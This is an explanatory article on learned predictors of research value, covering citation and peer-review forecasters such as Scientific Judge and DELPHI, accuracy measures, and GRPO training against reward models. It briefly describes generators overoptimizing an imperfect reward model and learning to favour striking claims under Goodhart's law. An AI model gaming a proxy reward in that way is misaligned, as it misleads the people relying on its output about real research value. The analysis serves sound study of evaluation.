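# Learned predictors of research value and their proxy objectives

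## What is a learned predictor of research value?

A learned predictor of research value is a model that scores or ranks pieces of research by their predicted success. It may predict from two abstracts which paper other scientists will cite more, or how much a proposed change to a computer program will move a test score. Most current predictors are large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots. Some developers train them further on past outcomes such as citation counts, peer-review scores or benchmark results (numerical scores on a fixed test). Others ask a general-purpose model for a forecast without further training.

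Interest in these predictors arose because an LLM can write plausible research proposals quickly and cheaply, but finding out whether a proposal is any good takes far longer. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid 43 researchers to carry out one natural language processing idea each, and the average project took 103 hours. An earlier study by the same group had an LLM generate 4,000 ideas, of which about 200 were distinct, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). At 103 hours each, carrying out those 200 ideas would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

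Machine-learning experiments need less human labour and more computing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, assembled records of 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or about 65 hours each. Those that trained a mid-sized model to write code averaged around 400 hours. Computing constantly limits research agents, which are LLM-based programs that propose, run and analyse experiments on their own. According to *AIM* (2026), which presents a method for managing such an agent's ideas, most of the resources go to getting reliable evidence about an idea, not to proposing it. The agent therefore needs a way to choose which ideas to test.

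### Value, label and estimate

Research value is what a piece of research contributes to knowledge or use. Datasets record it only indirectly, through outcomes that correlate with it to some degree. A predictor learns to forecast one of these outcomes, called its label, and its score is an estimate of that label. The score can therefore be a poor measure of research value either because the label reflects that value imperfectly or because the predictor forecasts the label inaccurately.

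*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the chain. Its goal is a model that recognises ideas with the potential for long-term impact. It defines a paper's impact as the sum of its expected citations in each year after publication, with no end date. Nobody can observe that sum, so Tong and colleagues use the citations that papers have actually collected. They pair papers from the same field and year and label the one with significantly more citations. Their predictor, Scientific Judge, reads the two titles and abstracts and picks one. Its pick may disagree with the citation record, which may itself disagree with merit. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers of high potential attract few citations at first and become influential later.

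If all three quantities could sit on one scale, the relation would be:

estimate − value = (estimate − label) + (label − value)

An accuracy test measures only the gap between estimate and label. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), which trains research agents on predicted experimental results instead of real ones, splits this gap into random noise and bias, which averaging more forecasts doesn't remove. The paper's method runs roughly a tenth of the experiments for real and uses the results to correct the forecasts. This can shrink the gap between estimate and label but not the gap between label and value, because a real run only produces another label.

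A predictor can estimate its label accurately even when the label is a misleading measure of research value. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had LLMs propose changes to small programs for past data-science competitions, ran each change, and recorded how the score moved. One competition asks for a program that predicts which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. An LLM proposed adding a column that marks whether the giver's username is known. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations (measured against the spread of all the changes tried on that task), and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five forecasters, had predicted 2.96. That is an excellent estimate of the label, which here is the change in score. But judging by the column's name, a giver is recorded only when somebody gave a pizza, so the column leaks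 the answer, and a program that relied on it would not help predict whether a new request will succeed.

Labels can also be noisy or biased, whatever they stand for. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so part of every measured change may be chance variation in training, and they can't say how well even a perfect predictor would do. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) label a candidate program with the best score that it or any later revision of it reached. They acknowledge that this introduces a bias, because the agent that produced their data revised programs with strong early scores more often, which gave those programs more chances to reach a high score.

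### How close the estimate comes to the label

Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature, and an invented example shows how they differ. An agent has four ideas. The second column shows the gain each idea would give if run, and the last two columns show the forecasts of two predictors, P and Q.

| Idea | Measured gain | Forecast by P | Forecast by Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 3 |
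| B | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 83% | 83% |
| **Rank correlation** | | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **R²** | | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which a predictor picks the item with the better recorded outcome. For example, two predictors, P and Q, might each compare four ideas, A, B, C and D, which make six pairs. If P is wrong only about A and B, and Q is wrong only about C and D, both score five out of six. Random guessing would average 50%.

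That 50% floor and the difficulty of the task both depend on the rules of the test. Foster and colleagues throw out near-ties, where run-to-run noise could decide the winner. Tong and colleagues keep only pairs with a clear gap in citations, which makes the task easier. But they also ask every question twice, swapping the order of the papers, and give credit only when both answers are right. Random guessing would then score 25%, and a model that always picks the first paper would score zero. This is probably why one small model scored below 10% before it was trained as a judge. Comparing pairwise accuracies from different papers therefore requires checking these rules first.

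Rank correlation compares two whole orderings. It runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (exactly reversed). The usual version, Spearman's, takes the difference d between each item's predicted and actual rank and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) for n items. P and Q each place two ideas one place away from their actual rank, so Σd² is 2 and both score 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

Yet an agent that can run only one experiment would do much better with Q, which ranks A first, for a gain of 6, than with P, which ranks B first, for a gain of 2. Wang and colleagues note that in real experiments, too, a good overall ranking may miss the few best candidates. They therefore also report regret, the gain lost by missing the best idea when the agent can test only three of the sixteen.

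R² takes the sizes of the gains into account. Bansal and colleagues plot predicted against measured changes and fit a straight line; R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the measured outcomes explain. It is 1 when every point lies on the line and 0 when there is no straight-line relation. Q has a higher R² than P because it gave its highest forecast to the one idea with a large gain. R² can be 1 even when the forecasts are the wrong size, as with a predictor that halved every gain, so Bansal and colleagues report the slope of the line separately.

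They prefer R² because it is related to the payoff from choosing. If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, the idea with the highest forecast achieves on average √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. An R² of 0.25 therefore gives half of the available gain. This is because √R² is the correlation r between forecast and outcome (assuming r is positive), and an idea whose forecast is k standard deviations above the mean forecast has an expected outcome r × k standard deviations above the mean outcome. On average, the top forecast and the top outcome in a pool are equally many standard deviations above their own means, so the ratio of the gain from choosing by forecast to the best possible gain is r. With bell curves, this ratio is the same for any pool size, but that may not hold for real forecasts.

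None of these measures shows when the outcome became known. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of skill at designing experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) observe that most dedicated tests of research judgement are retrospective: the papers already have their citations when the model ranks them, so its training data may include the answer. A prospective test records the predictions before the outcomes exist. Jaffe and Sherburn also distinguish agreement with real outcomes from agreement with expert opinion, which is itself a forecast.

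### From ranking a list to training a generator

Predictors score finished papers, untested ideas and planned experiments. A finished paper contains its results, while an untested idea may be only a page of prose. A planned experiment has no results yet either, but it can come with a lot of detail. For example, Bansal and colleagues showed their forecasters the existing code, its score and the exact lines to change.

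A predictor that is accurate on one kind of input may not be accurate on another. Si and colleagues had expert reviewers score ideas before anyone carried them out, and had other reviewers score the finished projects. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the LLM's ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1, while the human experts' ideas stayed at about 4.8. Across the 43 projects, the larger drop for the LLM's ideas was statistically significant, but the final lead of the human ideas was not. This matters for a predictor like Scientific Judge, which learns from the abstracts of published papers and then scores ideas that nobody has tried.

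Uses of a predictor also differ in selection pressure, which is how hard people optimize the score. This pressure is lowest when the predictor ranks a fixed list, as when a funder sorts forty applications. A bad score can lead the funder to reject a good application, but the applicants didn't write to get a high score from the predictor.

Pressure on a predictor rises when it picks the best of many generated candidates. In Foster and colleagues' system, an agent drafts 15 versions of its next program, the predictor compares them two at a time in a knockout tournament, and the agent runs only the winner. Winners from larger pools have more extreme scores on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two candidates averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifteen averages 1.74. A candidate can score that high because it is good or because the predictor overrates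 it, and a larger pool contains more candidates of both kinds.

A predictor is under the most optimization pressure when its scores are used to train a generator, a model that proposes ideas or experiments. The predictor then serves as a reward model. Tong and colleagues use Scientific Judge in this way, and *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) trains a generator on a learned score for impact. *TIGER* (2026) uses reward models of individual researchers' tastes. With this kind of training, the predictor's errors affect which ideas the generator writes as well as which ones are kept.

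The training method is reinforcement learning. The generator writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the generator's internal parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. The program compares each score with a baseline, which older methods get by training another model, called a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which saves computing resources by dropping the critic. The generator instead writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average score serves as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its score minus this average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If four ideas score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last idea more likely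 and the others less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the credit goes to the whole answer, so the method does not identify which part of an idea earned the score. Most versions add a penalty that keeps the generator close to its starting point.

Tong and colleagues adapt this to a predictor that can only compare ideas. Scientific Judge compares each idea in the group with every other and picks the better one each time. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Because the reward depends only on how an idea compares with the rest of its group, training reinforces the best ideas in the group even when all of them are poor.

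The score becomes a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training maximizes in place of research value. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes a worse guide to what it stands for once someone makes it a target. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that training too hard on an imperfect reward model made true performance worse.

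## How well can models forecast which papers will be cited?

Citation counts are the easiest label to collect, because databases already hold them for millions of papers. But citations take years to accumulate, and a funder choosing among projects can't wait that long. Researchers have therefore tried to forecast the count from other scientists' first reactions or from the paper's text.

### Forecasting from early reactions

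James Weis and Joseph Jacobson of MIT took the first route in 2021 with DELPHI (Dynamic Early-warning by Learning to Predict High Impact). It predates the LLM predictors and does not use the text of papers. According to *Algorithms predict the success of publications*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, it used 29 indicators, mainly citation counts and data on authors' networks, from biotechnology journals between 1980 and 2019.

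DELPHI forecasts a paper's score on a variant of PageRank, Google's formula for ranking web pages. A citation from an influential paper counts for more than one from an obscure paper, and a correction for age stops old papers from ranking high merely because they have had longer to collect citations. In MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science*, Weis and Jacobson single out a pattern of second- and third-order citations as helpful to the forecast (citations of the papers that cite a paper, and citations of those in turn). Such citations indicate that other scientists are building on the work as well as noticing it.

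DELPHI was meant to find "hidden gem" research, which will matter a great deal but comes from less famous groups and starts with few citations. Weis and Jacobson report that some mid-ranked journals have a higher average predicted impact than some top-ranked ones, and that even the lowest-ranked journals in their data contain papers with medium to high predicted impact. But these are DELPHI's own scores, so we can't confirm that the papers are hidden gems until enough time has passed to measure their actual impact.

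DELPHI's best-known accuracy figure comes from a blinded retrospective study in which it identified 19 of 20 seminal biotechnologies from 1980 to 2014, according to the abstract of Weis and Jacobson's paper. That is a good hit rate on known successes, but it doesn't show how many ordinary papers DELPHI would also flag. Horizons describes the result differently, reporting that DELPHI determined correctly in 19 of 20 cases whether a paper would land in the top five percent. Taken literally, that would be no achievement, because answering "no" for every paper would also be right 19 times out of 20.

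Critics responded quickly on Twitter. Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford quoted Goodhart's law. Daniel Koch of King's College London objected that a system that defines impact by citations ends up optimizing "scientific self-reference". Andreas Bender, who directs an innovation campus in Berlin, expected the system to perpetuate existing academic biases. Julia Gala de Pablo of the University of Tokyo did not want software like this to analyse her "clearly Hispanic-sounding female name" when funders allocate money.

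Weis and Jacobson replied that a score built from a broad set of features can identify important work that citation counts alone would miss at the same date, and may be harder to manipulate than a simple count. They want experts to use the score alongside their own judgement. They also propose that funders back several clusters of research that rarely cite one another, so that a field doesn't spend all its money on one mistaken theory, as they say Alzheimer's research did on the amyloid hypothesis.

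MIT Media Lab concedes in a footnote to the same reply that before a paper has any citations, DELPHI has only reputational features to use, such as the author and the journal. On publication day, DELPHI therefore relies on the same signals that the search for hidden gems was meant to get past. Once a paper has several citations, the citation graph becomes the dominant feature, and DELPHI can identify work that others have started to build on. That is useful to a funder but comes too late for anyone deciding whether to do the research. An untested idea has no citation graph, so scoring it requires a predictor that works from text.

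### Forecasting from the text

Scientific Judge is a learned predictor of citations. Tong and colleagues start from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a free online archive used mostly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. They pair papers from the same subcategory and a similar date, and keep a pair only if the more-cited paper leads by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count. Papers with 20 and 12 citations qualify because the lead of 8 is 40% of 20, but papers with 100 and 80 don't because the lead is only 20%. In the first version of the paper, from March 2026, this leaves 696,758 pairs, 57% of them from physics and 23% from computer science.

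The model reads the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. In training, which uses GRPO, the model writes eight answers for each pair, and each answer scores 1 if it names the paper with more citations and 0 if not. The model learns only from pairs where some of the eight answers are right and some are wrong, because otherwise every score equals the group's average. The reward depends only on the final letter, so a correct answer with bad reasoning scores the same as one with good reasoning.

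The test pairs are clearer cases than the training pairs. In the main test, the more-cited paper leads by at least 32 citations and by at least half of its own count. For papers from 2025, which have had little time to collect citations, Tong and colleagues pair a paper from the top quarter of its subcategory with one from the bottom quarter that was posted within five days of it.

The table shows results for two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 30 billion (30B) and 4 billion (4B) parameters. The figures in brackets are for the same models before training as judges. Tong and colleagues later revised the paper, using 720,341 training pairs and larger test sets for the first two rows.

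| Test | Model | March 2026 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 30B | 80.6% (66.3%) | 82.7% (69.7%) |
| Papers from 2025 | 30B | 78.2% (71.6%) | 83.1% (71.7%) |
| Biology | 30B | 71.2% (45.0%) | 70.6% (65.0%) |
| Biology | 4B | 57.5% (56.9%) | 56.3% (53.1%) |

In the March version, training the 30B model adds 14.3 points on the main test but only 6.6 on papers from 2025, which suggests that much of what it learned did not carry over to newer work. The later version has 904 pairs from 2025 instead of 514, and the gain on them is larger, at 11.4 points.

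Biology is a harder test, because the papers come from a different archive and a field that the training data barely cover. The test has only 160 pairs, so the 4B model's gain of 0.6 points in the March version amounts to a single pair. The 30B model's gain falls from 26.2 points in the March version to 5.6 in the later one, almost entirely because the untrained model's score rises from 45% to 65%. Training can't explain that rise, so it must come from how Tong and colleagues tested the model, perhaps from the settings they used to generate answers.

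Transfer between fields was also uneven. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30B model on computer science alone, its score in the March version rose by 6.4 points on physics and fell by 6.6 on mathematics.

General-purpose models do nearly as well without this training. In the March version, the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 75.7% on the main test, about five points behind the 30B judge. In the later version, GPT-5.4 Thinking scores 81.6% to the judge's 82.7%, and it leads by four points on computer science papers. The judge's remaining advantage may be its size, since a small model takes less compute to run many thousands of times while training a generator.

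### How much of the gain is better judgement?

For these scores, a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing scores about 25%. A model can therefore score higher either by learning more about which papers attract citations or by no longer basing its answer on the order of the papers.

The published scores put limits on how accurate each model would be on an ordinary test, which asks about each pair of papers once, in a random order. The published test asks about each pair in both orders, and a model fails the pair unless it picks the right paper both times. If it was right in only one order, the ordinary test would give it half a point on average. The untrained 30B model failed 33.7% of the pairs in the March version's main test, so its ordinary accuracy was between 66.3%, if it was wrong both times on all of them, and 83.2%, if it was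 right once on all of them. The same calculation gives the trained model a range of 80.6% to 90.3%.

Some of the 14.3-point gain probably comes from greater consistency between the two orders, but how much can't be determined from the score alone. The two ranges overlap, so consistency could in principle account for the whole gain. That is unlikely, because the untrained model would then have been wrong in both orders on at most about 5% of pairs and the trained model on at least 14%, so training would have made such errors more common.

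Results for the smallest model show that training does more than remove the effect of order. Before training, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 7.0%, so its ordinary accuracy was at most 53.5%, barely better than chance. After training it scored 72.1%, which is a lower limit on its ordinary accuracy. After accounting for order, the improvement is at least 18 points, though some of it could come from the model learning the required answer format. Titles and abstracts contain information about future citations that a small model can learn to use.

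### Phrasing, topic and citations per year

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan of TCS Research, an Indian industrial laboratory, object in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* that Scientific Judge compares papers with different goals, so it may respond to surface cues such as the phrasing of results or the popularity of the topic. A large improvement reported in an abstract is probably a good sign of future citations, but an idea that nobody has tried yet has no results to report. They also object that a choice between two papers discards the size of the difference in citations, so a paper with 40 citations and one with 500 are both recorded only as beating a paper with 20.

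An example from Tong and colleagues makes the first objection plausible. The 30B judge compares two papers posted a week apart in July 2025, one on a training algorithm and one on generating training data, and correctly picks the algorithm paper. Its reasoning covers publication date, topic and relevance, practical impact, research dynamics and "citation momentum", and concludes that algorithms last longer than data methods in a fast-moving field. This is a sensible way to forecast citations, but it hardly assesses whether the algorithm works.

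Kale and colleagues try to remove the first cue. They take computer science papers from 2010 to 2024 and have an LLM extract each paper's research goal and a description of its idea, leaving out the results. Their reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reads the goal and the idea and predicts one of five classes. The classes depend on citations per year, which is the paper's citation count in March 2026 divided by its age:

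| Class | Citations per year |
|---|---|
| Very Low | up to 0.32 |
| Low | above 0.32 and below 5 |
| Medium | from 5 to below 15 |
| High | from 15 to below 40 |
| Very High | 40 or more |

Under this rule, a paper with 60 citations is classed as High if it is two years old (30 a year) and Medium if it is ten years old (6 a year). Dividing by age is fairer than comparing raw counts, but it assumes that citations arrive at a steady rate. If the older paper had collected 50 of its 60 citations in its first three years, it would have been High then, with about 17 a year, and later fallen to Medium although its contribution had not changed.

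The reward model predicts the correct class for 48.0% of nearly 7,500 test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without further training. The classes are almost equal in size, so always predicting the same one scores about 20%. The untrained Qwen3 model predicts High for nearly every paper and scores 20.7%. The reward model's prediction is within one class of the truth for 90.6% of papers, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5 and about 62% for always predicting Medium.

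GPT-5 had no training examples showing where the class boundaries lie, which probably accounts for some of the gap. It rates papers in the Very High class 1.79 classes too low on average. But the reward model also has a much higher rank correlation than GPT-5 (0.76 against 0.40), and rank correlation depends only on the order of the predictions. The reward model has therefore learned something about which ideas get more citations, as well as where the boundaries are.

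Kale and colleagues' reward model may still be relying mostly on topic. Each paper supplies one goal and one idea, so the data rarely if ever contain two ideas for the same goal with different outcomes. The model could do well by scoring the popularity of the goal and making little use of the idea. Kale and colleagues spread their sample evenly over years and classes, but they do not adjust the label for subfield, and some subfields produce far more citations than others. Scientific Judge controls for topic better because its pairs come from the same subcategory, though Kale and colleagues control better for how results are phrased. A simple check would be to give their reward model the goals without the ideas and see how far its accuracy falls.

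### Whether the tests look forward in time

A forecast should use only information available when it is made. Kale and colleagues draw both their training and test papers from 2010 to 2024, and they describe no test on later years. The reward model can therefore learn from the success of papers published in 2022 and then predict the citations of a paper from 2015.

Tong and colleagues hold back papers from 2025 for testing, which separates the training and test papers by publication date but not by citation date. Their citation counts appear to date from December 2025, since the prompt gives 10 December 2025 as today's date. If so, the count for a training paper from 2023 includes citations it received during 2025, and the judge has learned about citing habits in 2025 from data that a forecaster in January 2025 would not have had.

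Newer benchmarks are more careful to separate past data from future data. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses about 98,000 AI papers, with those from October 2023 to September 2024 for training and those from the following 12 months for testing. The task is to predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first 12 months. The predictor is given the paper's title and abstract, its authors, the earlier papers that most influenced it, and the scientific record before its publication. Author data such as past citation counts are frozen at the publication date, so the inputs can't reflect a researcher's later success.

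Even with this design, the training labels can leak information from the test period. The 12-month citation count for a paper from September 2024 isn't complete until September 2025, at the end of the test period. A predictor trained on all those counts would be using citations that were not yet available in October 2024.

*Proof of Time* (2026) uses the same principle for a wider range of questions, splitting its material by date to test forecasts of citations, peer-review awards, the research directions of faculty members, and record scores on benchmarks. Its premise is that what often matters most is whether an idea stands the test of time. This is hard to combine with quick testing. A 12-month count soon gives a result to check against, but Ajith and colleagues themselves describe it as a measure of early scholarly attention and an imperfect proxy for impact. A ten-year count would be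 closer to lasting influence, but a developer would have to wait ten years to check a new forecast. (Papers that win recognition late are a separate problem, which the section on fashionable topics takes up.)

### What raises citations without adding value

Better test dates can give a more accurate estimate of how well a model forecasts citations. Citations are still an imperfect measure of research value, because a paper's count also depends on what its authors do after publication and on who happens to see it.

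Authors can raise their citation counts by citing themselves, and the effect goes beyond the self-citations. *Does Self-Citation Pay?* (Fowler and Aksnes, 2007) studied more than half a million citations to articles by Norwegian scientists. After statistical controls, each additional self-citation was associated with about one extra citation from other people after one year and about three after five years. Subtracting self-citations from the label would therefore not remove their influence. The effect could matter most for short-term labels, because papers in *PreScience* average fewer than six citations in their first year and a few extra would be a large share of the total.

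Greater visibility can raise a paper's citations even when it comes by accident. ArXiv lists each day's new papers in order of submission time, and some authors time their submissions to land at the top. In *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv*, Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated these authors from those who reached the top by chance. In astrophysics, papers that came first by accident had a median citation count 44% higher than papers further down. Quality is an unlikely explanation, since chance had assigned the position. Scientific Judge learns from the same archive and requires a citation lead of only 30% to keep a pair of papers, so an accident of timing could decide which one is labeled better.

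Some findings that are probably wrong also attract many citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More than Replicable Ones*, found that among studies in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to repeat, those that failed to replicate were cited more than those that succeeded. The difference persisted after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards when a result is more interesting. The evidence comes from fields far from machine learning, so the size of the effect in machine learning is unknown.

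These defects affect predictors differently depending on their inputs. For a model given only titles and abstracts, a paper's place in the daily list is mostly noise, which makes some labels wrong but gives the model little to learn from. Reputation is an input to DELPHI and to *PreScience* predictors that use the authors' records, and such a model will forecast citations better if it rates well-known authors higher. That is a real improvement if the aim is to anticipate attention, but a fault if a funder is looking for neglected work.

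Citations can still be useful, and some ways of counting them are closer to research value than others. MIT Media Lab points to a 2020 comparison in which age-corrected PageRank identified milestone papers better than more common measures did. But a striking claim is visible in the abstract whether or not it is true, so if such claims attract extra citations, a text-based judge can learn to prefer them. Matching papers by field and date does not prevent this. More training pairs would average out chance effects of timing but would teach this preference more reliably.

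## How well can models forecast peer review, and what do review scores measure?

Peer review supplies a label much sooner than citations do. In 2021, NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, issued its decisions four months after its submission deadline. Reviewers also receive the full paper, so their scores can reflect flaws that don't show in the abstract. But a score depends on the reviewers as well as the paper, which limits how accurately any model can forecast it.

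### Building a review predictor

Developers can collect training data from OpenReview, a platform where conferences manage peer review and publish much of it afterwards. Each example pairs a submission with the scores and comments it received. According to Tong and colleagues, earlier systems such as CycleResearcher and DeepReview typically learned from reviewers' feedback by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the examples it is shown. Other developers give a general-purpose LLM a list of criteria and ask it for scores, without training it on reviews.

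A predictor can take the whole paper or only the abstract as input, and it can output a score, an accept-or-reject decision or a choice between two papers. A score keeps more information than a decision, because a paper just above the threshold and an outstanding one are both simply accepted. A decision also depends on how selective the conference is.

Public reviews are sometimes a biased sample. For 2021, NeurIPS published the reviews of every accepted paper, but it published a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agreed. A predictor trained on these reviews would learn from too few rejected papers, and the authors who agreed may not be typical.

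### Two committees, one paper

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers had two committees independently judge about a tenth of the submissions. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

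| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected from random choices | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Some of the split decisions were close calls. The 2021 rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues allowed for papers that a committee's area chair (the member who recommends the decision) had said could go either way.

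Plain accuracy is a poor measure for a predictor of accept decisions. In 2021 the committees agreed on 77.0% of the papers, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed with a committee on 77.3%, because the average acceptance rate was 22.7%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, avoids this. By that measure, rejecting everything scores 50%, and one committee scores about 67% as a forecast of the other because it matches 49% of the acceptances and 85% of the rejections.

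The scores give a more exact estimate of the ceiling. Suppose each committee's average score is the sum of a judgement that both committees share, with variance S, and an independent error, with variance E. The correlation between the two committees' scores is then S/(S + E), which was 0.586 in 2021. A predictor that matched the shared judgement perfectly would have a correlation of √(S/(S + E)) with either committee's scores, or 0.77 for 2021.

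Correlation can be converted into pairwise accuracy. If scores are normally distributed, two sets of scores with correlation r put a random pair of papers in the same order with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. By this formula, a second committee would agree with the first on about 70% of pairs, and the perfect predictor would agree with it on about 78%. A predictor could therefore forecast a committee's scores better than another committee does, even if it knows nothing about a paper that reviewers in general don't. A result far above 78% on ordinary pairs would be suspicious, because the model might, for example, have seen the reviews in training.

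### Where the disagreement comes from

Cortes and Lawrence split each score from 2014 into three parts:

score = f + b + ε

Here f is the part of the score that all reviewers of a paper share, b is how generous a reviewer is in general, and ε is that reviewer's particular opinion of that paper. Fitting this model to about 6,000 scores gave variances of 1.28 for f, 0.24 for b and 1.27 for ε. Personal opinion therefore accounts for about half of the variance that remains after removing generosity.

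The same figures imply a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two single reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence treat this as consistent with the 0.55 they observed between committees, but each paper had at least three reviewers. Averaging three independent opinions would cut the variance of ε to about 0.42 and raise the correlation to 0.75, well above the observed 0.55.

Cortes and Lawrence's simulation also overestimates agreement between committees. It predicts that a second committee would accept about 63% of the first committee's choices, but the real figure was about half, a gap they consider small enough to be chance. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influence each other in discussion. Their agreement would then overstate how much an independent committee would agree with them, and any estimate of a predictor's ceiling based on it would be too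 high.

The committees disagreed most about the best papers. In 2021 one committee chose 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or other special attention and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that these choices also take account of factors such as interest to a broad audience. Still, the disagreement is a problem for anyone who wants a predictor to find the few most promising ideas, because the label is noisiest there.

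More careful reading might not remove the disagreement. In a survey at the same conference, co-authors ranked the papers they had written together and disagreed on the relative merits of two papers about a third of the time, even though they presumably knew the work better than any reviewer did.

### Do higher scores lead to more citations?

Two committees can agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers based on the number of references. To check whether the 2014 scores reflected more than agreement between committees, they looked up how often the papers had been cited seven years later. They used the logarithm of the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result.

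| Papers | Reviewers' rating | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact (yes or no) | 0.16 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 |

Decisions rested mainly on the quality score, which had no significant relation to citations for accepted papers and a weak one for rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers are better at recognising weak papers than at telling which good ones will matter. Some rejected papers became highly cited, and the most cited of them has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

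This probably understates how well the scores predict citations. Accepted papers were selected for high scores, and the narrower range weakens any correlation. The result for rejected papers has problems too, because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of 1,264, and some authors may have improved their papers before publishing them elsewhere. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) interprets the same experiment more favourably, arguing that the shared part of review scores predicts long-term citations better than chance. Both readings can be right, since a correlation of 0.22 is better than chance but leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained.

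In the table, citations are most strongly related to reviewers' confidence, which is not a rating of the paper's merit. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that clear writing also attracts citations. If so, a predictor could forecast both confidence and citations fairly well by recognising clear writing.

### A citation judge tested on review scores

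Scientific Judge, the predictor trained on pairs of papers with different citation counts, was also used to test how much citation counts and review scores have in common. Tong and colleagues gave it pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, and checked whether it picked the one with the better reviews. In the March 2026 version of their paper, the 30B model was right on 87.7% of pairs regardless of the order in which the two papers were presented, up from 76.8% before it was trained on citations.

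That is well above the 78% ceiling estimated from NeurIPS, but the pairs are much easier than ordinary ones because the test leaves out the contested papers that make peer review hard to forecast. According to the later version, Tong and colleagues first removed the papers whose reviewers were least confident and those whose reviewers disagreed most. They then kept only the top and bottom 10% of each year's papers by average rating. The resulting 611 pairs had a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

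The result shows that citations and reviews share something a model can detect from an abstract. It could be the quality of the research, since weak papers often make vague or modest claims, and both reviewers and later readers may respond to that. It could equally be clear writing or a popular topic, and the pairs are not matched by topic. The judge has no access to the proofs or experiments, so it can recognise a sound result only from how the abstract describes it.

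The untrained model already scored 76.8%, so most of the ability to separate these papers was there before any training on citations. Some of the gain from training may come from giving the same answer when the two papers are swapped. To tell quality from surface cues, researchers could rewrite all the abstracts in the same style, without changing their claims, and measure how far the accuracy falls. They could also test the model on pairs of papers on the same topic with equally polished abstracts, where one paper has a known error.

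### Predicting what experts think of an untested idea

Developers often label untested ideas with expert ratings, which are about as noisy as peer review. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), which presents a system for generating research proposals, two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. The three best LLM judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, and the paper concludes that LLM judges are a reasonable proxy for expert assessment.

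The comparison slightly favors the judges, because an average of two experts is less noisy than one expert and so easier to predict. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two as well as they agreed with each other would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average. The judges' correlation is a little lower, though with only 50 proposals the difference could be chance.

An LLM judge can also agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate training compared ten pairs of reports written by automated research systems, with five people judging each pair. The LLM judge agreed with individual participants 68% of the time, and two participants agreed with each other 58% of the time.

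The judge may simply have been good at finding the majority view, so its 68% agreement with individual participants does not show that it is a better scientist than they are. If each participant independently gives the majority view with probability p, two participants agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 58% when p is 70%. In that case, a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with individual participants 70% of the time, close to the observed rate. The observed rate is also very uncertain because it comes from only ten pairs, and its 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%.

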